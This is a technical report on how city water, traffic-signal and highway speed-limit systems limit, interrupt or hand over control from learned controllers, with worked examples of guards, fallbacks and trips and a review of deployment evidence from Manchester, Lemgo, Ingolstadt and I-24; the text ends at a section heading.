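# Safe shutdown and human override for learned controllers in city traffic, water and power systems

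## How city control systems are layered, and what shutdown and override mean

Cities run their traffic signals, waterworks, sewers and electricity networks through operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of this equipment follows fixed programs that engineers wrote. In a few places, operators have added a learned controller, which chooses actions using a rule learned from data or in simulation, or a controller that plans ahead with a mathematical model of the process. Operators hope to waste less energy, chemicals or road space. But a learned rule can go wrong in a situation nobody tested, and a city cannot respond by turning off the water, so operators need ways to limit, interrupt or replace such a controller while the service continues.

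*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) observes that learned controllers often beat classical ones in simulation but seldom reach production in safety-critical processes, and attributes this to the lack of a principled test for when one is safe to deploy. The paper's test, tried on two simulated plants, can return yes, no or "abstain". When the result is "abstain", a conventional controller stays in charge.

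### From the pump to the control room

Daytona Beach's *SCADA System Standards Manual* (2024) applies to two wastewater reclamation plants, a drinking-water plant, and wells, lift stations and stormwater pumping stations across the Florida city's service area. Each site needs enough local control to run by itself and a link to people elsewhere.

The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor moves in response. In city plants the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged local computer with a fixed control program. It computes many of its corrections with a PID formula, which uses the present error, the accumulated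 error and how fast the error is changing.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) sits above the local loops and lets operators monitor and control many sites. In NIST's example, the control centre polls field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed. Many field devices can also act on their own programming, so a pump may keep running if its link to the control centre fails.

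Engineers often number these layers using the Purdue model. Level 0 is sensors and actuators, level 1 local controllers, level 2 SCADA and the operators' screens, level 3 site-wide systems, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, places predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at 4 and 5. Nearly all its examples are advisory, such as early warning of a failing machine. Small pre-trained models inside PLCs, for tasks like load balancing, come closer to control.

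A learned controller that acts usually belongs at level 2 or 3, where it sends setpoints down to the PLCs. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) call this setpoint scheduling, a layer above the PID loops that hold each variable at its target. *OperAItor* (2026), a simulated chemical-plant design, enforces this arrangement by letting its supervisory agent change permitted setpoints but giving it no way to write arbitrary values to the plant's physical inputs.

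If the learned controller stops running, the local loop keeps holding its current setpoint. Removing the learned controller is therefore much less disruptive than stopping the plant, provided someone has decided in advance which setpoint should apply next.

### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses trial and error and a numerical reward to train a policy, the rule that maps what a controller observes to an action. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe running an RL policy on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, the policy read 50 measurements and chose setpoints and on/off commands for the equipment. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so the best policy was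 the one that used the least energy over time while respecting 59 limits on actions and 24 on later measurements. The software could guarantee the limits on actions because it considered only actions that met them. It had to predict whether later measurements, such as a water temperature half an hour ahead, would stay within their limits, and the predictions could be wrong. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The team retrained its model daily, a form of online learning, whereas a frozen policy changes only when engineers install a new release.

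Model predictive control (MPC) plans with an explicit model of the process instead of learning by trial and error. At each step it plans a short way ahead within stated limits, carries out only the first move, then measures again and replans. The fresh measurement keeps a modest error in the model from accumulating. Luo and colleagues chose RL partly to avoid building, validating and maintaining a detailed physical model of every building, and Bloor and colleagues note that MPC's calculations become hard when the process is strongly nonlinear or uncertain. They also point out that standard RL does not by itself provide the stability guarantees that control engineers expect. Bloor's group has combined the two methods by putting an RL scheduler above an MPC layer that enforces the constraints.

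The choice of method matters little for override, because either controller sends the PLC a number, and the PLC can check that number without information about how the controller computed it.

### Four kinds of override

A statement that people "can always override the AI" might mean any of the following, and they give very different protection.

| Kind of override | What happens | What runs the equipment next |
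|---|---|---|
| Changing one action | A person, or a fixed rule (a safety guard), blocks or alters a single output | The learned controller |
| Handover to a fallback controller | A simpler, trusted controller takes over | The fallback controller, until a rule or a person restores the learned one |
| Manual control | A person commands the equipment, at the machine or from a screen | The person |
| Trip to the safe state | Protective equipment forces the condition in which people are safe | Usually nothing, until a person resets the trip |

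Luo and colleagues' system had the first two. The building management system checked each action and could modify it before passing it on, and it could also return to its normal rule-based controller. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an earlier system from the same line of work, for Google's data centres, that combined more of them: a check in the cloud and another on site, automatic failover if the controller breaks a safety constraint, ordinary rules as backup, and a human override that supersedes any AI action.

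The first two kinds can overlap. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a "shielded" design in which a supervisory layer accepts an RL action only if it meets preset stability and safety conditions. Otherwise, an MPC or another stabilising controller supplies the action.

A separate safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out trips. NIST describes an SIS as sensors, logic and actuators meant to bring a process to its safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. NIST says it is often fully independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in them cannot disable it. Standards grade how reliably each safety function must work, using safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. Because a trip is disruptive, engineers try to act before one is needed. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026)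 describes two such methods from the older literature: loops that cut production automatically as reactor pressure nears its trip limit, and "safe parking", which moves a disturbed plant to an intermediate operating point where it can wait.

### The ordinary hardware and software

Shutdown and override don't require new technology. The simplest device is the hand-off-auto switch on or near a pump. In DeKalb County's *SCADA Guidelines and Standards* (2021), written for a water utility in Georgia, turning the switch away from "auto" disables the PLC's commands to that pump in both the PLC's program and the wiring. No fault higher in the control system can reverse that. With the switch in "auto", the operator can still use the SCADA screen to choose between commanding the pump manually and letting the PLC's program run it.

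DeKalb County also distinguishes two kinds of interlocks, which are conditions that shut equipment off. Hardwired interlocks, such as a motor's over-temperature trip, work in every mode, but software interlocks work only while the PLC is operating the equipment. A person who takes over by hand no longer has the software interlocks' protection.

The most common safety guards are limits on a controller's output and on how fast that output can change. A value limit replaces a requested output *u* with max(*u*min, min(*u*max, *u*)), as the course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* set out. A rate limit caps the change from one step to the next. A controller that adds up past errors will keep adding while a limit holds its output back, and then overshoot when conditions recover. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes the standard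 fix among PLC suppliers, a function that freezes the accumulated term whenever the output reaches its maximum or minimum.

A watchdog timer triggers a response if a controller fails to send its regular "I am alive" message (a heartbeat) before a deadline. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) notes that a watchdog on the same machine is quicker and cheaper, while one on a separate machine is less likely to fail along with what it monitors. This is a reason to put the timer in the local PLC when a learned controller runs on a distant server. *Integrating Externally Developed Systems For SNS Linac Cooling And Vacuum*, which describes a design for a particle accelerator's cooling system, calls for heartbeat monitoring at both ends of the link.

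A watchdog detects only missing messages, so a controller that sends bad setpoints on time will not trigger it. The response to a timeout also needs as much thought as the timer. With the watchdog instruction in Rockwell Automation's *COM_IO_WDOG*, a missed network command resets all of the controller's outputs. That may suit a conveyor belt, but it could be the wrong response for a pump that keeps drinking water disinfected.

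Bumpless transfer is a handover without a jump in output. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* gives the simple form, which sets the incoming controller's bias at the moment of switching to *b* = *mo* − *Kc* × *e*, where *mo* is the current output, *Kc* the controller's gain and *e* the current error. The controller's first output, *Kc* × *e* + *b*, then equals *mo*. Alternatively, the idle controller can track the live value continuously. Yokogawa's *Automatic Backup for PLC's* describes a small stand-alone controller that passes the PLC's output through during normal operation and takes over if the PLC fails.

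A process can take time to settle even after a smooth switch between controllers. When Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the ordinary one, they discarded two hours of data after every change so that one controller's effects would not count in the other's score.

### Why "off" is not always safe

The safe state of equipment is the condition in which people are protected. For a bench saw, that means switched off. CISA reminds operators that each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures.

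When the signals at a road junction go dark, traffic keeps moving, and drivers arriving from several directions have to work out the right of way among themselves. Flashing red, which in the United States means every driver must stop before proceeding, is safer than a dark signal, but it needs power and a working flasher.

At a drinking-water plant, shutting off only the disinfectant pump sends undisinfected water into the mains. Shutting off the water too is safe until the storage tanks are empty. Then the pressure in the pipes drops, taps and fire hydrants run dry, and contaminated groundwater can seep in through leaks.

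On a power grid, generation has to match consumption at every moment. Disconnecting one faulty line protects people, but shutting down the whole grid causes a blackout. NIST describes a scenario in which losing a communications network might be enough to start one. Operators can no longer monitor and control the system, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads until it reaches water treatment and sewage collection. Daytona Beach prepares for power loss by requiring batteries that can run each PLC for at least five minutes while the site switches to emergency power.

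### One dosing pump, overridden four ways

As an illustration, suppose a plant treats 400 cubic metres of water an hour and doses it with chlorine. A learned controller sends the PLC a new dose setpoint every five minutes, currently 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). This dose requires 800 grams of chlorine an hour, so a pump that can deliver 2,000 grams an hour runs at 40% speed. The PLC accepts setpoints from the learned controller only between 1.0 and 3.0 mg/L, and only in steps of 0.2 mg/L.

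A fouled sensor now leads the learned controller to request 4.5 mg/L. The value limit cuts this to 3.0 and the rate limit cuts it again to 2.2, so the pump rises to 44%. This overrides one action but leaves the learned controller in control. Five minutes later it requests 4.5 again and gets 2.4, and the next request gets 2.6. The guard has slowed the error without stopping it, and two more requests would bring the dose to the 3.0 limit.

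The engineers have therefore added a rule that the PLC switches to a fallback controller after three clipped requests in a row or ten minutes without a watchdog signal. The fallback is a PI loop (PID without the rate-of-change term) that adjusts the dose to keep 1.0 mg/L of chlorine in the finished water. The analyser reads 1.2, so the error is −0.2; with a gain of 0.5, the proportional part is −0.1. If the loop started with a bias of 1.0 left over from its last use, the dose would fall at once from 2.6 to 0.9 mg/L, below the permitted minimum. Bumpless transfer instead sets the bias to 2.6 + 0.1 = 2.7, so the dose starts at 2.6 and falls gradually. The drawback is that the fallback starts from the faulty controller's last value and needs some time to correct it.

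Suppose an operator who distrusts the analyser turns the switch at the pump to "hand" and sets the speed to 40%. The dose returns to 2.0 mg/L, but the pump no longer adjusts to the flow. When demand halves overnight to 200 cubic metres an hour, the same 800 grams an hour gives a dose of 4.0 mg/L. The PLC can't enforce its 3.0 mg/L limit because the switch has disconnected it from the pump.

The remaining protection is the trip. Its separate analyser, which is hardwired and therefore active in every mode, measures more than 2.5 mg/L of chlorine in the finished water. The trip stops the dosing pump and closes the plant's outlet valve at the same time, because stopping the pump alone would let water with no chlorine leave the plant. The town then draws on 2,000 cubic metres of stored water, enough for ten hours at the night-time rate or five at the daytime rate. Within that time, someone has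 to find the fault, deal with the overdosed water and reset the trip.

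## Learned traffic-signal timing behind a hardware monitor

Two devices, usually in the same roadside cabinet, separate a learned policy from the lamps at a road junction. The signal controller runs the timing rules engineers set for that junction. A conflict monitor checks the lamp circuits and takes the junction out of normal operation if crossing traffic gets green at the same time. A bad policy can easily make a junction slow or unfair, but it can't produce conflicting greens unless the signal controller is faulty too.

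### From the policy to the lamps

Engineers group the movements that can safely run together into phases, called stages in Britain. Suppose east–west traffic has green and the policy selects the north–south phase.

1. The policy reads the latest estimates of queues and waiting times and requests the north–south phase.
2. The signal controller checks the request against its own rules, such as the minimum green that lets pedestrians finish crossing. If the request breaks a rule, the controller stays in the present phase.
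3. If the request passes, the controller runs yellow and then a short all-red, for lengths that the policy can't change, before it gives north–south green.
4. Throughout, the conflict monitor checks the lamp circuits for greens that must never appear together.

Step 3 matters because nobody can take back a phase change once yellow has begun, as Bodagala and Bodagala note in *UCATSC* (2026), a simulation study of signals that rely on cameras. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and is 50 metres from the stop line when yellow appears. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 15 × 1 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 52.5 metres to stop, 2.5 metres more than is available. Driving on means covering perhaps 70 metres to clear the junction, which takes 4.7 seconds. If yellow and all-red together last four seconds, the driver can neither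 stop nor clear the junction in time. Five seconds would be enough. A policy allowed to shorten these intervals could reduce delay somewhat but leave drivers without enough time again.

In the United States, the equipment makers' standard, NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021), lists the controller and the monitor as separate hardware units joined by a high-speed data link. According to EDI's *MMU-16E*, the data sheet for one such monitor, the two units exchange controller outputs, field inputs and faults in real time, which makes it possible to compare what the controller ordered with what the lamps are showing. The monitors in Econolite's *Traffic Cabinet Components and Accessories* (2021) cover up to 16 signal channels and respond to faulty operating voltages as well as to conflicting signals.

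When the monitor detects a malfunction, the junction's signals switch to flashing, the traffic equivalent of a trip to the safe state. The Texas transport department's guidance, *Flashing Operation*, calls for flashing red on every approach after a malfunction. During routine maintenance, a crew may instead flash yellow on the main road and red on the side road if the main road is much busier.

British junctions have no flashing-red mode. After a serious fault the signals normally go dark, and drivers treat the junction as an unmarked one.

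Neither the controller nor the monitor checks whether the timing is sensible. In one of Bodagala and Bodagala's simulated stress tests, their controller without a limit on waiting left one direction without green for 1,881 seconds, or about 31 minutes. With the limit, the wait never exceeded 90 seconds. A conflict monitor would have detected nothing in either case, so engineers have to write a maximum wait into the rules.

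### Limiting what the agent can change

Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, built steps 1 to 3 for a congested junction in Lemgo, Germany. Traffic engineers had defined eight phases. Every second, the agent (the software that carries out the policy) chooses which of seven phases to request. A separate logic unit inserts the eighth, all-red, where a safe change requires it. This unit also enforces minimum green times and intergreens, the gaps between one green and the next, and ignores any request that would cut short the pedestrians' green.

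The agent's inputs include the phase it is requesting and how long it has been requesting it, so it can learn in training how the logic unit responds. The engineers wrote the unit's rules in commercial software that already runs real signals. On the street, the unit would run in the junction's controller and the agent on a computer beside it. The junction would also need extra cameras or radar, because the existing sensors could not supply all the data the agent needed.

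In February 2022 Fraunhofer, the German research organisation behind the project, reported that the agent improved traffic flow by 10–15% in simulation and would be tested on the street in the coming months. No results from that test appear to have been published.

*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (Meess, Gerner and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with even less control, designed for Ingolstadt, a Bavarian city with more than 100 traffic-responsive junctions. For each phase, the agent sets only the earliest and latest times at which the local controller may switch. After the earliest time, the local controller switches as soon as its sensors have registered no vehicle for a set period, and at the latest time it switches regardless.

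Engineers fix an admissible range for each phase, from *T*min to *T*max, and the arithmetic keeps the agent inside it. In *First steps towards real-world traffic signal control optimisation by reinforcement learning* (2024), the agent produces two outputs, *p* and *q*, each between 0 and 1, and the software converts them:

latest switch = round(*p* × (*T*max − *T*min)) + *T*min

earliest switch = round(*q* × (latest switch − *T*min)) + *T*min

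With a range of 10 to 40 seconds, outputs of 0.5 and 0.4 set the latest switch at 25 seconds and the earliest at 16. Two zeros set both at 10 seconds, and two ones set both at 40. Even a nonsensical output therefore produces a timing that the engineers have already accepted. Meess and colleagues argue that this ensures a minimum level of performance in traffic the agent has never encountered. However, control is slower because the agent can change its numbers only once per signal cycle.

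In simulation, the agent improved traffic flow at one junction by about 20% on average over the city's real signal timings, but in some traffic situations it did no better. In June 2024 the full system was still unfinished, and street deployment was planned but had not begun.

*Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022) describes a street trial of a similarly restricted controller that used MPC instead of a learned policy. The trial covered four junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, for two hours around midday on four days in June 2021. The program measured traffic, planned new timings, sent them out and waited four minutes before starting again. It changed only the splits, meaning how the signal cycle divides between phases, and checked that the junction controllers could accept each new timing before sending it. Researchers and city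 engineers watched the controllers' own displays and the cameras, including a view of a motorway exit in case the queue reached the motorway. Afterwards they restored the timings they had recorded beforehand.

### Greater Manchester: control from the cloud

RL has controlled real traffic signals in Greater Manchester, where VivaCity, a British maker of AI traffic sensors, worked with Transport for Greater Manchester, the public transport authority. Cameras at the junction detect and classify road users and send the data to a cloud-hosted policy that VivaCity trained in a simulation of the same roads. VivaCity's hardware in the roadside cabinet receives the policy's decision and acts on the signals.

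*Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, a Highways News excerpt from the company's 2021 conference paper, describes the early growth. In 2020 the company controlled three neighbouring junctions independently of one another. A year later, a single agent made the decisions for five junctions along a main road on the Manchester–Salford border.

VivaCity also built alerts for faults and poor performance, and tuned their thresholds, so that it could stop watching the system constantly. By the time of the 2021 paper, the agent was running unmonitored from 7 am to 7 pm at one junction, in a test against another control method. The alerts went first to VivaCity's own team. For human override, an alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can hand the junction back to the old system, and that person would most obviously work in the authority's control room.

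In 2022 the Smart Junctions 5G consortium, led by VivaCity, published measurements of how well mobile networks supported this kind of control. The agent evaluates its actions every 600 milliseconds, and VivaCity counts any delay under two seconds as real time. Over the public 4G network, data usually reached the cloud 200–300 milliseconds after the camera captured the image. But twice in one week, the average delay rose above two seconds for about half an hour on every sensor at every junction at once, which a city would be unprepared for if it planned only for one junction failing at a time.

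The consortium had hoped a private 5G network would do better. When it worked, the delay fell to about 100 milliseconds. But the sensors at the 5G junction were online with acceptable delay only 60.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% and 95% at two junctions on 4G. The 5G cell went down for long periods, and someone had to restart the network core by hand. The consortium had at first treated latency as the important measure, but concluded that reliability mattered more.

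When a sensor lost its connection, the control system used a fail-safe value in place of the missing data. The consortium reported that this kept the junction safe but greatly reduced performance, because the system could effectively no longer detect vehicles or pedestrians. The learned controller stayed in charge and worked from the substitute data, so this does not count as a handover among the four kinds of override. SCOOT, the conventional system that ran the same junctions at other times, was an obvious candidate to take over after a long outage. The consortium did not describe what runs a junction if the cloud is cut off.

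### Journey times in Manchester and Cambridge

VivaCity's best-known result is a 23% cut in journey time. The company presents it as an average from real-world trials, but Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public digital programme, describes it as the reduction at one junction in Salford in 2021, after trials at 15 junctions over four years. The other published figures vary considerably.

| Reported change | Where | Compared with | Published by |
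|---|---|---|---|
| 45% less waiting | Simulation of six junctions, 2021 | Simpler vehicle-responsive control | Highways News, from VivaCity's paper |
| 30% shorter journeys | Key routes in Manchester, early results, 2021 | Existing control | Highways News, from VivaCity's paper |
| 23% shorter journeys | One Salford junction, 2021 | Not stated | VivaCity |
| 13% shorter journeys | Two neighbouring junctions on 4G, 2022 | SCOOT | Smart Junctions 5G consortium |
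| 5% shorter journeys | A pedestrian crossing on 4G, 2022 | SCOOT | Smart Junctions 5G consortium |
| 6% shorter journeys | The same crossing on 5G, 2022 | SCOOT | Smart Junctions 5G consortium |
| Similar journeys | Cambridge pilot | Recalibrated MOVA | Connecting Cambridgeshire, quoting VivaCity's chief executive |

All of these figures come from VivaCity or the consortium it led. The company said it would try to get an independent evaluation of the system's performance. Transport for London has independently validated how accurately the sensors classify road users, which is separate from how well the agent times the lights. The evidence for the 5% and 6% results is particularly weak, because each seems to rest on a single day of learned control.

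The Cambridge comparison is the most informative because the agent was compared with a recently recalibrated conventional system, MOVA. MOVA optimises a single junction, while SCOOT, the system used in Manchester, coordinates several. Engineers have to recalibrate both as traffic changes. VivaCity wrote that SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30% over time and that many authorities can't afford to recalibrate it. If Manchester's SCOOT settings were out of date, any freshly tuned system would have had some of the agent's advantage there. In Cambridge, the agent matched MOVA's journey times for motor traffic but did not improve on them.

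VivaCity's remaining claim in Cambridge was that its cameras detect pedestrians and cyclists better than traditional methods do, which would let the city give these road users priority. That may well be worth paying for. Because the claim concerns only pedestrians and cyclists, falling back to a well-maintained MOVA would lose little performance, at least for motor traffic.

### "Never been deployed"

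VivaCity's reinforcement learning (RL) agent began controlling junctions in Manchester in 2020. Müller and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed RL signal control, and Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote the same in *The Real Deal*, their 2022 review of the obstacles to it. Also in 2022, Fraunhofer's project manager called his Lemgo team the first in the world to test deep RL for signals under real-world conditions.

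Chen and colleagues probably missed VivaCity's work because they searched Google Scholar, while VivaCity presented it at a trade symposium and on its website. "Deployed" can also mean anything from a limited trial to permanent service. In the 2022 trials, the agent controlled the signals only on certain days of the week, and SCOOT controlled them on the others.

The review's list of obstacles has proved more accurate than its statement about deployment. Chen and colleagues named uncertain detection, unreliable communications, compliance with signal rules (along with the ability to explain and audit decisions), and the mix of road users. Manchester had the communications problem almost exactly as they described it. The Lemgo and Ingolstadt designs address the compliance problem by giving the agent no authority over the rules.

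### What goes wrong outside the simulator

Research in 2026 has concentrated on how learned policies perform when conditions differ from those in training. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained policies in one simulated environment and ran them in another that differed in a controlled way, using ten road networks modelled on five real places. Every kind of difference made the policies perform worse. The most damaging was a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between a request to change the lights and the change itself, which a countdown can cause. Network delays in Manchester are usually far shorter, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of 4G delays.

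Enforcing the signal controller's own rules caused a typical performance loss that was among the smallest in the study. The team applied American phase-order rules, the strictest of which allow each phase only one successor, by dropping every forbidden request and holding the current phase. Action masking, which removes forbidden phases from the policy's options, reduced the loss further. A city can therefore keep its ordinary signal controller in charge of the rules and lose relatively little performance.

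Faulty sensors were harder to deal with. Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 methods of adapting a policy to changed conditions. Except when the problem was in carrying out actions, no method helped on every network. When detectors failed, even the best method tended to make traffic worse than leaving the policy uncorrected. This strengthens the case for handing the junction to a simpler controller when detectors fail, instead of adapting the learned one.

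A learned policy can also perform worse because traffic has changed, even while all the equipment works normally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) simulated one junction, where reinforcement learning cut average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with well-tuned actuated control, which extends a green while vehicles keep arriving. On a very different traffic pattern, a policy trained on a single pattern did worse than actuated control on some movements, including the busy eastbound ones, while a policy trained on three patterns still did better on most. A bridge closure or a new shopping centre could produce that kind of change, and neither the signal controller nor the conflict monitor would register a fault. The paper leaves sensor failures to later work.

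Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, came closer to street conditions with a test rig that joined real roadside sensors, software that reconstructs missing or corrupted sensor data, and a commercial signal controller. Over about nine hours, the system had a decision available in 99.79% of 32,389 control cycles and never recommended anything outside the signal plan. In the other 0.21%, about 68 cycles, the signal controller would have to continue without a recommendation, which it can easily do because it already holds a complete timing plan.

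False data are more troublesome than missing data because a watchdog timer does not catch them. *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, from the university transport research centre CCAT, describes a University of Minnesota study that simulated an attack of this kind on four junctions in Hennepin County. In normal traffic, the RL controller beat a fixed-time plan. Under false data, its performance deteriorated quickly, while the fixed-time plan was unaffected because it uses no live data. A fixed-time plan stored in the cabinet is therefore a good fallback when operators no longer trust their sensors.

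## Variable speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville

Since 8 March 2024, a learned controller has set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. The state runs the road from a regional traffic centre. The controller runs 24 hours a day on a road used by more than 160,000 vehicles daily, making this a much larger deployment than any of the junction trials. Its main purpose is to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, so that fewer of them reach the back of a queue at 70 mph.

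*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the deployed code, the formulas for the checks on the policy's output, and six months of figures on how often those checks acted.

### One policy for 67 gantries

The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart, 34 westbound (towards Nashville) and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, the software goes through the gantries in each direction one at a time. It starts with the one furthest downstream, which is the last one a driver reaches. For each gantry, the policy receives five numbers:

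- the traffic speed at the gantry's own radar sensor
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time a vehicle is in front of the sensor
- the speed at the sensor of the next gantry upstream
- the occupancy at that upstream sensor
- the limit just selected for the next gantry downstream

The policy then selects 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The speeds and occupancies are averages over 90 seconds, which smooths out sensor noise but makes them always slightly out of date. A car doing 65 mph covers about half a mile, the distance between two gantries, in each 30-second cycle.

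In training, the reward was a weighted sum of three terms:

reward = *w*a × adaptability + *w*s × safety + *w*m × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours a gradual reduction in the limit on the approach to a queue, and the mobility term favours high limits when traffic allows them. *MARVEL* (2023), an earlier simulation paper from the same group, gives the weights and the formula for each term.

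The group trained the policy on eight simulated gantries upstream of one busy on-ramp, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. It then tested the same policy on a simulation of all 34 westbound gantries. All 67 gantries on the real road use identical copies of the policy, so the group did not have to train a separate controller for each. The drawback is that the policy has no input for the legal maximum speed at a particular gantry, so a later check has to impose it.

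### Four checks, in order

When a group of signs slows traffic, the US manual on road signs allows the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. Successive signs can show 70, 60 and 50 mph, for example, but not 70, 50 and 30. The safety term in the learned controller's reward makes violations less likely but can't rule them out.

Invalid-action masking does rule them out, by removing options before the policy selects one. If *a*ahead is the limit for the next gantry downstream, the software removes every option *a* for which

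*a* > *a*ahead + 10

In the 70-50-30 example, the software starts at the last of the three gantries, where traffic is crawling and the policy selects 30. The middle gantry can then show only 30 or 40, not 50. If the policy selects 40 there, the first gantry can show at most 50. If it shows 50, drivers see 50-40-30, and the 60 and 70 limits appear on gantries further upstream. Reducing the limit from 70 to 30 takes four steps, or about two miles of road.

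Zhang and colleagues added the mask after training, so the policy never learned to allow for it, whereas the Lemgo agent could learn during training how its logic unit responds.

The remaining three checks are safety guards that change a limit after the policy has selected it. The first is speed matching. The traffic centre required limits close to the actual traffic speed, so that it could explain them to motorists, even if this prevented more ambitious schemes for breaking up traffic waves. Large mismatches are most likely at the two extremes, so the guard acts only there. With *f*(*v*) as the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10, the posted limit *V* is:

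- if the policy selects 30: *V* = min(*a*ahead + 10, *f*(*v*))
- if the policy selects 70 and occupancy is at or above a threshold: *V* = *f*(*v*)
- otherwise: *V* = the policy's selection

The software keeps the limit between 30 and 70 mph. Suppose the policy selects 30 while traffic is moving at 47 mph and the next sign shows 30. Rounding the traffic speed up gives 50, but the 10 mph rule allows only 40, so the sign shows 40. If the policy selects 70 in dense traffic moving at 42 mph, the sign shows 50. The corrected limit is an input for the next gantry upstream, so a correction at one sign can affect the limits selected for the signs behind it.

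Next comes the maximum limit:

*V*′ = min(*V*, *V*max)

The maximum is 70 mph on most of the road, but 65 or 55 mph at some gantries. Operators at the traffic centre can set a lower maximum, for example during roadworks.

The last guard, debounce, removes a single high sign between two lower ones. A driver who meets 30-60-50 would speed up for half a mile and then have to slow down again. The software replaces the middle limit with the higher of its two neighbours:

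*V*″ = max(*V*′upstream, *V*′downstream)

The sequence becomes 30-50-50. The local rule forbids only single high signs, so 30-60-50-40 can stand.

The maximum limit comes after masking, so it can create a drop between gantries that masking never checked. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this. If an operator caps one gantry at 50 in light traffic, the formulas alone leave 70 on the gantry before it. Presumably operators also lower the limits on the gantries leading up to the roadworks, or the traffic centre's own software catches the problem.

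All four checks are quick arithmetic on the current readings. Unlike some shields for power-grid controllers, they don't simulate what will happen next.

### What the traffic centre controls

The policy and its checks run in the AI Decision Support System (AI-DSS). It sends speed limits to SmartWay CS, the state's traffic management software, which checks that they break no constraint before posting them. SmartWay CS can therefore catch mistakes by the AI-DSS before drivers see them. Both layers are software, and the system has no equivalent of the conflict monitor in a signal cabinet. It needs one less than a traffic signal does, because a wrong speed limit can't send crossing traffic into the same space.

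The clearest published way for operators to override the policy is to lower the maximum speed limit it can post. The policy still chooses the limits up to that maximum. A diagram in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024), the group's earlier account, shows an operator accepting the plan. But 67 gantries on a 30-second cycle produce nearly 193,000 settings a day, so an operator can hardly review each one.

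The Tennessee Department of Transportation planned to measure how often operators changed or ignored the system's suggestions. Its *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) concluded that both were rare, but based this on interviews with four staff members and gave no counts. Only one interview covers the AI-DSS in operation, and its questions concern the months when the system still followed fixed rules. How often operators step in under the learned policy is therefore unknown.

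Zhang and colleagues also do not describe what the signs show if SmartWay CS rejects a set of limits or loses its link to the AI-DSS. The obvious fallback is the rule-based algorithm that set the limits before March 2024. In June 2024 the group was still running it on live data alongside the learned policy, without posting its limits, so a replacement set was available every 30 seconds. During shorter faults, the AI-DSS interpolates missing sensor readings and the learned policy stays in control, much as VivaCity's agent did in Manchester.

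### From open-loop test to live control

The state switched on the variable speed signs on 20 June 2023, about nine months before the learned policy took control of them. From 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy ran in an open-loop test. It selected limits from live radar data, and the engineers compared those limits with the traffic. When they disliked the results, they adjusted the masking and guards and tested again.

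An open-loop test can show whether a policy chooses sensible limits for the traffic it observes, but not how drivers would respond to them, because the limits drivers see come from another source. On I-24 this limitation was probably minor, since another algorithm was already controlling the same signs and the designers expected few drivers to comply. It would matter much more for a controller that directly affects its process, such as one that sets a chemical dose.

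The team has kept this staged approach for later versions, using five separate software environments:

| Environment | Run by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Vanderbilt University | Debugging with live data |
| Testing | Vanderbilt University | About a month of running each new version on live data before release |
| Demo | The state | Listed by Zhang and colleagues without further detail |
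| Production | The state | Controlling the signs |
| Production mirror | Vanderbilt University | Watching the live system and responding quickly to faults |

After the month of testing, engineers connect the new version to the current SmartWay CS and go through a checklist of expected responses before moving it to production. By December 2024, the team had put 16 releases through this process. Each release covered the whole AI-DSS, so some changed the speed-limit algorithm and others added data feeds or unrelated functions.

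The policy is frozen between releases. The Tennessee Department of Transportation writes that the AI-DSS "is now learning from real-world scenarios", which suggests online learning, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe any. They extracted the policy from simulation and deployed it, so the state probably meant improvements that people make from one release to the next. The difference matters for safety because a month of testing covers the live policy only if it stays the same after testing.

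### How often the guards acted

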